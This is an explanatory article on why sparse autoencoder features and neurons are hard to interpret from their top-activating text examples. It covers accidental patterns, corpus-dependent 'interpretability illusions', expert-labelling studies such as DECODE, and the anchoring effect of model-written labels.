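# Why a learned feature is hard to interpret from its training-data examples, and what model-written summaries add

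## What activating examples are and how they are used

An activating example is a snippet of text on which one internal unit of a neural network is active. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, collect these snippets to find out what the unit represents. If the snippets with the highest activations all come from recipes, the obvious guess is that the unit represents recipes, though it might instead represent cooking in general or lists of quantities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, calls using these examples the simplest way to explain what makes a part of a network activate.

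Training adjusts the numbers in a network until its predictions improve. Nobody assigns the units a meaning, so people have to guess afterwards what each one has come to represent.

### Tokens, neurons and polysemanticity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector, a list of numbers that is the model's internal state at that token and layer. In GPT-style models, this vector depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it. A neuron is a single entry in the vector. Its value on a given token is its activation, so a 128-token passage gives 128 activations for each neuron.

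Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. For example, someone who looks only at the citations that activate this neuron will conclude that it detects citations and miss its response to the other kinds of text.

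The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of possible internal states. These directions overlap, which would cause confusion if many features were active together, but most features are rare and few coincide. For example, a passage is seldom in both Arabic and Korean, so the two languages can share neurons with little confusion.

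Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example without superposition, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and there are four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model predicts that case perfectly but has to spread its guess over three tokens in the others, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always has to split its guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower.

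### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its standard form in two formulas. The encoder turns the internal state into features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the model's internal state at one token. W_enc is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each feature, and b_enc holds one learned constant, a bias, for each feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The result f is a list with one activation per feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original state from that list:

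x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has one column in W_dec, which is the direction it contributes to the internal state. The decoder's bias, b_dec, is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues also subtract b_dec from x before encoding. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises activity in f. Kim and colleagues say that typically fewer than 1% of features are active on any one input.

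A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the internal state have only two entries and the SAE three features, A, B and C. On the token "density" the state is x = (2, 1). Feature A has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6) and bias −0.5, which gives

0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.7

and, since 1.7 is positive, ReLU leaves it as it is. Feature B has weights (−0.6, 0.8) and bias −0.2. Its sum is −1.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.6, so its activation is 0. Suppose C also comes out at 0. If the decoder column for A is (1, 0.5) and b_dec is (0.2, 0.1), the reconstruction is 1.7 × (1, 0.5) + (0.2, 0.1) = (1.9, 0.95), close to the original (2, 1). On the next token, "of", the state might be (1, 0.5), and the same sum gives A an activation of 0.6.

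This training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, without any reference to meaning. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one concept, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists reasons to doubt that sparsity is a good stand-in for interpretability. Still, the gain in interpretability over neurons can be large. Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script, while only one of the model's 512 neurons had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and it had a single Arabic snippet. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs as widely used and notes that researchers have scaled them to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

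What comes out of the training is a numbered list of features without names. The rest of the work consists of naming them.

### From a corpus to a label

To collect activating examples for feature A, a researcher chooses a corpus, cuts it into passages, runs them through the model and records the value of A at every token. The value is usually zero. The researcher then ranks the passages by their highest single value, so a passage with one strongly active token ranks above a passage with thirty weakly active ones. The researcher takes a fixed number of passages from the top of the list, cuts out a window of text around each peak and shades the tokens by their activation. In the toy case, a snippet containing "density of" would have "density" shaded dark and "of" shaded faintly.

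The reader then looks for what the shaded tokens have in common, and what the text before them has in common, since a feature may respond to a word only in certain contexts. Snippets often include text after a shaded token, but that text cannot have affected the token's activation. The pattern may be in meaning or in form, so a reader who looks only for a shared topic can miss it. Kim and colleagues give the example of one feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors. Finally, the reader writes a label, which is a description of a few words.

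Reading activating examples by hand is slow. Kim and colleagues report that an SAE usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of activating examples, so researchers who inspect them manually tend to look at a sample of about a hundred features. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers commonly give the examples for the remaining features to a language model and ask it for a label.

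### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Most people who look up a feature today use a website that has already collected its activating examples. Neuronpedia has a page for each feature and a search over 50 million features and other vectors. A typical page is the one for feature 6548 in an SAE for layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

Neuronpedia shows three labels at the top of this page: "references to density in various contexts", "density" and "density of things". Language models wrote all three, and the model's name appears below each label. The settings list the corpus as the Pile, a public text collection, and the sample as 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The corpus on such a page need not be the data that the model being studied learned from, although people often speak of "training-data examples".

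Two lists of tokens follow, headed positive and negative logits. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate for the next token, and the lists contain the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. Bricken and colleagues compute such lists from the feature's decoder direction and the model's output weights, without any activating examples, so the lists are evidence about the feature's effect on output rather than the input that activates it. The raised tokens include the expected "densities" and "density", but also "packs" and "Denny", which none of the three labels covers.

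Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. For this feature it is 0.384%, which would be about 18,000 tokens over the whole sample. This figure is unrelated to the feature's subject.

The main part of a Neuronpedia feature page is the list of top-activating examples. Readers can switch between a short snippet and the full passage, enter new text to see the feature's values on it, or steer the model by setting the feature by hand and observing the output. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, they can also vote on labels and add their own, and some labels have a score of up to 100.

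Neuronpedia pages differ a good deal in how clearly they show what a feature represents. One feature of a larger Gemma model is labeled "dashboard", and the tokens it promotes most are "Dashboard", "dashboard" and their variants. Its density is 0.003% of a sample of about 3.1 million tokens, so it is active on roughly ninety tokens, few enough for one person to read in a sitting. Feature 2878 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is harder to interpret. Neuronpedia gives it the labels "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators", none of them with a score. The tokens it promotes are words like "and", "to" and "for", which fit nearly anything. Its density is 2.132%, so it is active on about 100,000 tokens of the sample, and a reader who goes through a few dozen has seen well under a thousandth of them.

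### Where the practice came from

The idea is older than language models and deep learning. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell responded strongly to edges at certain orientations. Neuroscientists call the images that a cell responds to strongly its preferred stimuli, and researchers later looked for the preferred stimuli of units in artificial image-recognition networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed which patterns in the training images activate a given unit. It became common to look at the nine images that activated a unit most strongly.

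Vision researchers could also synthesise an image from scratch by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without further constraints, this tends to produce something like noise. It is harder to do with text, because a token cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can. Even for images, Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which strongly activating natural examples could be more useful than synthetic ones for helping people predict a unit's responses. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues were publishing activating text examples for every feature in 90 SAEs. Real examples also remain in use for images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks image patches by a feature's activation and interprets the feature from the top 50.

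Activating examples need no labels, which helps explain why the method has lasted. Some other ways of characterising a neuron require a dataset in which people have already marked the concepts, and they can find only those concepts. Activating examples can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, and because they are real data, that pattern does at least occur in the world.

### The inference and where it can fail

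The procedure relies on the inference that a feature represents what its activating examples have in common. Sometimes the evidence for this is strong. In the corpus that Bricken and colleagues used, Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active. That is about 600 times its share of the corpus, which chance does not explain. The comparison with the corpus matters because a trait that is common everywhere will also be common among the examples. A list of snippets alone does not include that comparison.

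The inference can go wrong in three places: the sample, the reader, and the limits of input evidence.

The Arabic feature shows how activating examples can mislead. Arabic script made up 98% of tokens where the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% where it was barely active, so someone who starts with the strongest activations sees almost entirely Arabic script. A collection of active tokens also omits Arabic text that the feature doesn't respond to, such as several instances of the prefix "al-" where a different feature was active instead. Nguyen and colleagues add that the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may reflect only one of several types it responds to, and that the most informative inputs may not be in the dataset. The interpretation can also change with the corpus, as it did when people interpreted directions inside BERT, an early language model.

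Even a good sample of activating examples can support more than one interpretation. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, and the picture doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. More pictures help if some contain only one of the two. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cautions that readers may project familiar concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. The same review points out that highly activating examples often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. This seems more worrying to me, because it means that a pattern in the examples is weak evidence that the feature is a real unit of the network's computation.

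Even a good sample of activating examples, read carefully, shows only which texts coincide with activity in a feature. It doesn't establish which part of a text caused the activity or how the feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE, which learns only from recorded activations, could in theory pick up structure in the data that plays no part in how the network functions. To check, they set the Arabic feature to zero while the model processed Arabic text, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse.

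## Why people find a list of examples hard to read

Any ten passages of text have a lot in common. All ten might mention a person, contain a number and use the past tense. When the passages are a feature's activating examples, most of what they share has nothing to do with the feature, and the reader has to guess which shared properties do.

### Patterns that appear by accident

A short calculation shows how many accidental patterns to expect. Take a property that half of all texts have. The probability that ten texts picked at random all have it is

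(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

or slightly less than 0.1%. But a reader looks for any pattern at all, so many properties get a chance to appear. Suppose there are 5,000 properties that the reader would notice, each present in half of all texts and independent of the others. The expected number that all ten texts share is

5,000 × 1/1024 ≈ 4.9

All the examples in the list would therefore share about five irrelevant properties, in addition to whatever activates the feature. The probability that they share none is below 1%. The figure of 5,000 is invented, and real properties are not independent. Correlation between properties leaves the average at five but makes the number vary more, so some lists would have no irrelevant shared properties and others would have dozens.

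Longer lists help if the reader requires every text to share a property. With twenty texts, the expected number of properties that all of them share by accident falls to 0.005. But readers usually forgive a few exceptions. If they accept a property shared by at least 18 of the 20 texts, the expected number rises to about one, and if they accept 16, it rises to about thirty.

A property shared by all the examples is much better evidence if it is rare. If one text in twenty has a property, the probability that ten random texts all have it is about one in ten trillion. The Arabic feature was so convincing because Arabic script is rare.

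Researchers have sometimes accepted patterns that only a few of the examples share. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave graduate students the 25 examples that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model. The students noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25, because three matches would be unlikely in randomly drawn sentences. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average.

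That reasoning works for one rare pattern but not for thousands. A property present in 1% of sentences has about a 0.2% chance of occurring three or more times in 25, so among 5,000 such properties, about ten would by chance. But the patterns the students found covered 65% to 80% of the examples, so a typical pattern occurred in about five of the 25, more than the minimum of three. Five matches are very unlikely by chance for properties this rare, so coincidence probably explains only some of the patterns. Only one student read each list, so the experiment doesn't show whether another would have found the same patterns.

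*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a check that illustrates the role of coincidence, though the reader was a language model. PRISM writes five descriptions for each feature. For the check, the researchers had the language model describe groups of unrelated sentences. They then measured how often text written to fit a description activated the feature more than control text did, where 50% is chance. The descriptions averaged 54%, close to chance. But the best of each feature's five averaged 68%, compared with 85% when the sentences really were activating examples. Trying several guesses and keeping the best will produce some apparent support even when there is no pattern.

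Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare visual inspection to a Rorschach inkblot test. They warn that researchers can unintentionally pick samples that suit their idea, and that inspection involves many small choices that affect the result. With activating examples, these choices include how many exceptions to allow and whether to look at the shaded token or the text around it. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into a hypothesis that could prove false and then test it.

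### What makes the real pattern hard to see

Even without coincidences, a reader may not be able to tell what activates a feature. It could be a shaded word's spelling, its meaning or the words before it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked at SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One feature had the model-written label "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin", which starts with the same four letters. A short list of examples could easily include "coffee" but not "coffin", and the label would then look correct. Another feature, with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was strongly active on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether such a feature mixes several concepts or has a bad label.

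Under a rubric in *ScopeSAE* (2026), the rater first decides whether a feature is tied to one word family ("run", "running", "ran"), a concept that different words express, a role in context such as contrast or explanation, or punctuation, fragments or noise. The rater then scores the clarity of the pattern from 1 to 5. A pattern with one or two exceptions still gets a 4, which is sensible for a noisy feature but also gives some accidental patterns a high score.

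Properties that tend to occur together are harder to separate. One neuron in the study by Geva and colleagues had examples about soldiers leaving their bases, aircraft attacking an Australian base and bombers flying to Japanese bases. The student described the pattern as military text ending in "base" or "bases". The neuron might instead respond to the word "base" in any sense, or to military operations. To tell which description is right, the reader would need a sentence about the base of a triangle or an attack on a harbour. Neither is likely to be among the strongest examples if the neuron responds most to the combination. A longer list of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the properties would keep appearing together.

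Sometimes the examples share a meaning but no word. "Backed", "endorsed" and "advocates" all express support, but a reader who scans for repeated words will miss the connection. It is also common to miss a shared form while reading for meaning. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues found patterns of form easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. This seems plausible, since people used to reading for content ignore details like a shared prefix or line break.

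A feature may also have several meanings. Feature 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had previously been labelled "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it seemed to have only one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* grouped 1,000 strongly activating texts by similarity and had a language model describe each group. The descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a". Anyone who writes a single description for all of these will either describe only the largest group or write something so vague that it fits most texts.

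However, the groups in this example could be three partial views of one kind of sentence, since "I worked there for a year" contains a time period, a personal experience and an indefinite article. PRISM also always makes five groups, however many meanings the feature has, and relies on the similarity of their descriptions to show when the feature has only one.

The pattern may even be a concept that the reader doesn't know. Suppose a feature tracks the entropy of a physical system, which is roughly the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. A reader who knows little physics notices that the feature is more active when the system is warm and when two gases mix. These seem unrelated, so the reader concludes that the feature is polysemantic, whereas a physicist would recognise that entropy is higher in both cases.

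Even experts may not recognize what some features represent. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* raised the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as a coherent, reusable unit of information in the network, which need not have a natural human description. So a reader who finds no pattern can't tell from the snippets whether the feature has no meaning, several meanings or one unfamiliar meaning.

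### How often people recognise the pattern

Despite these problems, people do much better than chance at telling which snippets belong together. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, without asking anyone to write a description. A reader saw five snippets of 32 tokens each. Four activated the same feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, didn't activate it. The reader had to find the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

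People were right 65% of the time across 56 features from a small language model, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Two readers tended to find the same features easy or hard, with a correlation of 0.87 on a set of 40 features, although each reader saw only three to five puzzles per feature.

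These results probably make the examples look easier to read than they are. The readers were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know SAE features well. The intruder had randomly chosen tokens marked, which may sometimes have given it away. Readers can also find an intruder from a vague impression, without being able to describe the pattern. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage, because they think a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. It is still a limitation for someone who needs a label, because a reader could find every intruder in the "base" snippets without knowing which of the three descriptions is right.

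### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues studied the harder task of judging whether descriptions fit, and did so for a whole SAE with 16,384 features, for layer 31 of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. Their program, DECODE, displays each feature's activating examples alongside descriptions from three language models. Each feature came with 20 examples, five from each quarter of its activating texts ranked by activation strength, so the experts saw weak activations as well as strong ones.

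Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability took part. After a 30-minute tutorial, each spent about two hours sorting the features into five categories:

- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary, as when one is active on "state" and the other on different words beginning with "sta".
- **Well explained:** the descriptions match the pattern in the examples.
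- **Missed syntax:** the descriptions leave out a pattern of form, such as a shared part of a word.
- **Missed context:** the descriptions leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the examples have no coherent pattern.

The experts first compared pairs of similar features to find incoherent splitting. They then decided whether the descriptions of each remaining feature were adequate and, if they weren't, finally looked for the reason. The 16,384 features were too many to read in two hours, so each expert assigned between 138 and 168 labels by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest.

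Kim and colleagues graded the results against a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. One of the paper's authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled these features independently. The author, who could consult the model's reasons, then chose the final labels.

The grade is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each category, F1 combines the share of its assigned labels that are correct with the share of its features that got the right label. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

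| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per label, stage 1 (pairs) | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Minutes per label, stage 2 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Minutes per label, stage 3 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Share of all features well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Share of all features noisy | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Macro-F1, labels by hand | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1, labels from the classifier | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
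| Macro-F1, both together | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The experts' own labels were far better than those the classifier derived from them. When both kinds of label were counted, an expert's session scored barely higher than the 0.36 of a baseline that sorted the features by their automatic scores, without any human judgement. However, the baseline recognised only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained. The experts' sessions recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features but missed more of the well-explained ones. Someone who plans to rely on the descriptions would probably prefer the experts' errors, since accepting a false description does more harm than rechecking a good one.

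Pooling the labels of two experts raised macro-F1 to between 0.50 and 0.54, and pooling all three raised it to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's labels with labels that another expert had assigned by hand, which changed 259 labels for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Majority voting contributed little, changing 21 labels for a net gain of nine. The score from pooling all three is also about the same as the 0.60 to 0.65 that the experts achieved individually on the features they labeled by hand.

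The experts' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.481 and 0.663. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 75% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The experts differed mainly in how many exceptions they allowed before calling a feature noisy rather than well explained. That choice also matters a lot for accidental patterns.

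Their level of agreement is not unusual. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience judged how a description of a feature's input related to a description of its effect on output. Given three possible labels, they chose the same one for 70% of 40 features (kappa 0.576). Annotators in the study of directions inside BERT also disagreed.

For all three experts, roughly 45% of this SAE's features ended up labelled noisy, but most of those labels came from the classifiers. Among the features that the experts placed in a final category by hand, only 18% to 24% were noisy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the program chose which features to show and favoured ambiguous ones in the later rounds. Even so, the 45% is more an extrapolation than a count of lists in which an expert looked for a pattern and found none. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that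 polysemantic features may deserve a category separate from the noisy ones.

The study covers three people and one SAE, at one layer of one model. Its reference labels are one author's interpretation, formed with help from a language model, so a macro-F1 of 0.62 measures agreement with that interpretation rather than with a known truth. The results for the rare categories are the least certain. The reference set contains only 16 cases of missed syntax and 11 of missed context, and the experts' totals for missed syntax ranged from 70 to 1,187 features.

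### How a suggested label helps and misleads

The experts could see the phrases on which the three language models agreed, and these suggestions affected how they read the examples. For feature 582, Expert 1 read the examples first and couldn't find a concept. The suggestions then gave the expert a specific concept to test against the examples, "careful examination of records". Several examples didn't match it, so the expert marked the descriptions as needing revision.

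Expert 2 worked in the opposite order. For feature 10361, the expert read the suggestion "missing", looked for it in the examples, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. In the third stage, the expert looked more closely, noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to "well explained". The expert reversed two other labels in a similar way.

Kim and colleagues attribute these reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one is given. The word "missing" may have led the expert to look for that word and overlook other ways of expressing the same idea. Anchoring could also have acted later, leading the expert to stretch the examples to fit a suggestion already in mind. "Citation omitted" seems a fair match for "missing", which favours the first explanation for this feature. Three reversals by one person are too few to show which effect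 is more common.

Kim and colleagues recommend that readers form their own hypothesis before they see any suggestions. The two experts who did so showed no sign of anchoring. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have been enough for feature 582, where the expert's only hypothesis came from the suggestion. Most people who look up a feature see the labels first, because a Neuronpedia page puts them above the examples.

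### The time it takes

The second stage of the DECODE study gives a measured speed for reading features. An expert took 0.75 to 0.93 minutes on average to judge whether the descriptions of one feature fitted its examples. For the whole SAE, that would be

16,384 × 0.75 minutes ≈ 205 hours

16,384 × 0.93 minutes ≈ 254 hours

or five to six weeks of full-time work. A sample of a hundred features takes about an hour and a half, which makes it easy to see why researchers usually stop there.

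The estimate could be off in either direction. The program tended to show the experts ambiguous features, which probably slowed them down. But they were judging ready-made descriptions, and writing one from scratch should take longer. They also worked quickly for the accuracy they achieved. The reference set took about eight hours for 233 features, or two minutes each, and at that speed the whole SAE would take about 560 hours.

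Most teams can't realistically read the examples for every feature in a larger SAE. An SAE with 262,144 features, the top of the usual range, would take one person 3,300 to 4,100 hours at the experts' speed, which is up to two years of work. Ronge and colleagues used SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reading all of them would take 13,000 to 16,000 hours. They also mention that Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features for a single layer. Reading those would take 425,000 to 527,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. At the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts, having one person judge each of those features once would cost $30 million to $37 million.

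## How the corpus and the choice of examples change the apparent meaning

What a feature appears to represent in a list of activating examples can change with the corpus searched and with which of the active snippets are shown. The reader usually didn't make either choice, and careful reading helps only a little because the list gives no sign of the examples left out.

### One neuron, three meanings

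The first clear demonstration came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and researchers often use the vector at that marker to represent the whole sentence. This vector has 768 entries, one per neuron, so each neuron has one value per sentence instead of one per token.

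The text that most strongly activated neuron 221 had an obvious pattern in each of three corpora, but the three patterns were unrelated, even though the neuron and the model were the same. Among Quora questions, the strongest activations came from those asking about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among Wikipedia passages, they came from those that began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In novels, they came from sentences in which a character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

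To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched four corpora and prepared lists of ten sentences. Some lists contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained those for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), and the control lists contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a list came from but not which kind of list it was. Two annotators read each list, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

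| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random Wikipedia sentences | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

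The patterns in the top-activating lists were not just coincidences of the kind that any ten sentences produce, since the random sentences had an agreed pattern much less often. A single reader would have made the contrast look weaker. In another 11 of the 29 random lists, one annotator found a pattern and the other didn't, so one person working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of them:

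(4 + 11/2) / 29 ≈ 0.33

The neurons did no better than random directions, so a clear pattern doesn't show that a neuron is a meaningful unit of BERT.

The patterns also changed from corpus to corpus. After merging the ones that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Each corpus had only five to eight neuron lists, so the weaker results for novels may be due to chance.

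### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion and propose three causes: the corpora are narrow, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A comparison with geography may help with the first two. Someone who tried to learn what "north" means by visiting the northernmost places in a country would find desert in Chile and an Arctic climate in Norway. The places in each group have similar climates because they are near each other, but neither climate is what "north" means.

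The four corpora occupy separate regions in the same sense. A simple classifier could use a sentence's vector alone to identify its corpus with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along any direction will therefore be different kinds of text in different corpora.

The sentences in a corpus that lie furthest along a direction can resemble one another simply because they are neighbours in the full space. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the similarities among the top ten sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in that space. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for directions without one (average scores of 0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are small, so this seems to me better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns than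 that they explain most of them.

Unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists for that corpus, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Unusual sentences can't fully explain the illusion either, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

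The annotators themselves differed a good deal. One reported 23 patterns for 40 directions and another reported 40 patterns for 25.

Some of BERT's directions did have a meaning that held across corpora. To find them, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five bands by a neuron's value and counted common words in each band. If the order of the bands were random, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily in 2 of the 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, it did so for 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a word. In all four corpora at once, it did so for only 1.9%. If the trends in the four corpora were independent, the expected figure would be

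0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278 ≈ 0.5%

so some neurons do track certain words everywhere. Most of the trends, however, held in only some of the corpora.

### Newer models and SAE features

The BERT study has limited reach today. It examined sentence vectors from the last layer of one model, looked only informally at two earlier layers, and predates the use of SAEs on language models. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked for replications on individual tokens and other models.

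An unsuitable corpus may hide the meaning of an SAE feature more often than it suggests a false one, because SAE features are usually zero. If a corpus contains nothing about songs, a search for examples of a song-title feature may return an empty list. The BERT search returned sentences with dates instead, because a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence and so any corpus produces a top ten.

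One response to the illusion is to search a varied corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez did this in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) for neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models. They chose neurons whose output weights match a particular token, such as "go", and expected these to behave more consistently than BERT's neurons. From 10,000 prompts in the Pile, which combines code, books, academic papers and other sources, they took the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. Of 50 such sets, 46 included prompts from at least three of these sources. A pattern that holds in both code and novels is more convincing than one found in Quora text alone.

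A mixed corpus solves the problem only if the top-ranked examples are mixed too. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two corpora overlapped in 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus outranked all ten from the other, so a top-ten list from the combined corpora would have left one out. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations come from one kind of text. Searching each corpus separately and comparing the lists would be safer.

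The closest later test on SAE features is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, and drew examples from the Pile, a web corpus called C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each condition they had a language model describe about 250 features and scored how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations. They then asked whether a feature kept its score when the corpus changed. Their measure was the intraclass correlation:

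ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that each feature has its own stable score, and a value near 0 means that one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features.

Across four scoring methods, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of feature scores between corpora was 0.03 to 0.15 for Pythia and 0.02 to 0.41 for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The mean scores did not show this inconsistency. For one scoring method on Pythia, the mean stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 in all four corpora while individual features' scores rose and fell.

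Some of the change in scores between corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for Python syntax should score badly on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. For one method, the ten highest-scoring features on the Pile overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on C4 less than two random selections would.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the corpora. When van der Ben and colleagues kept the corpus fixed and drew a new random set of examples, the ICC was below 0.2 for three of the four scoring methods, so redrawing the examples changed the scores about as much as switching the corpus did.

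The descriptions themselves remained similar across conditions, according to automatic comparisons of their text. This is evidence that the BERT result, in which the patterns changed completely, did not simply recur here. But automatic comparisons can miss important differences, and nobody in this study read the lists of examples blind, as the BERT annotators did. The study shows that the apparent quality of a description depends on the sample, but it does not establish that SAE features appear to have a new meaning in every corpus.

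### Why the strongest examples need not represent the rest

Even with the right corpus, a feature's strongest examples may be unlike the others. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 100 tokens, all from reports of court verdicts, and weakly active on 900 others, all from weather reports.

The 20 strongest examples are all verdicts. A reader who works down the list would first see a weather report at number 101.

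A random 20 of the 1,000 would contain two verdicts on average. The probability that it contains none is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

and the probability that it contains fewer than three is about 68%. Someone who required three matches before accepting a pattern, as Geva and colleagues did, would usually miss the verdicts.

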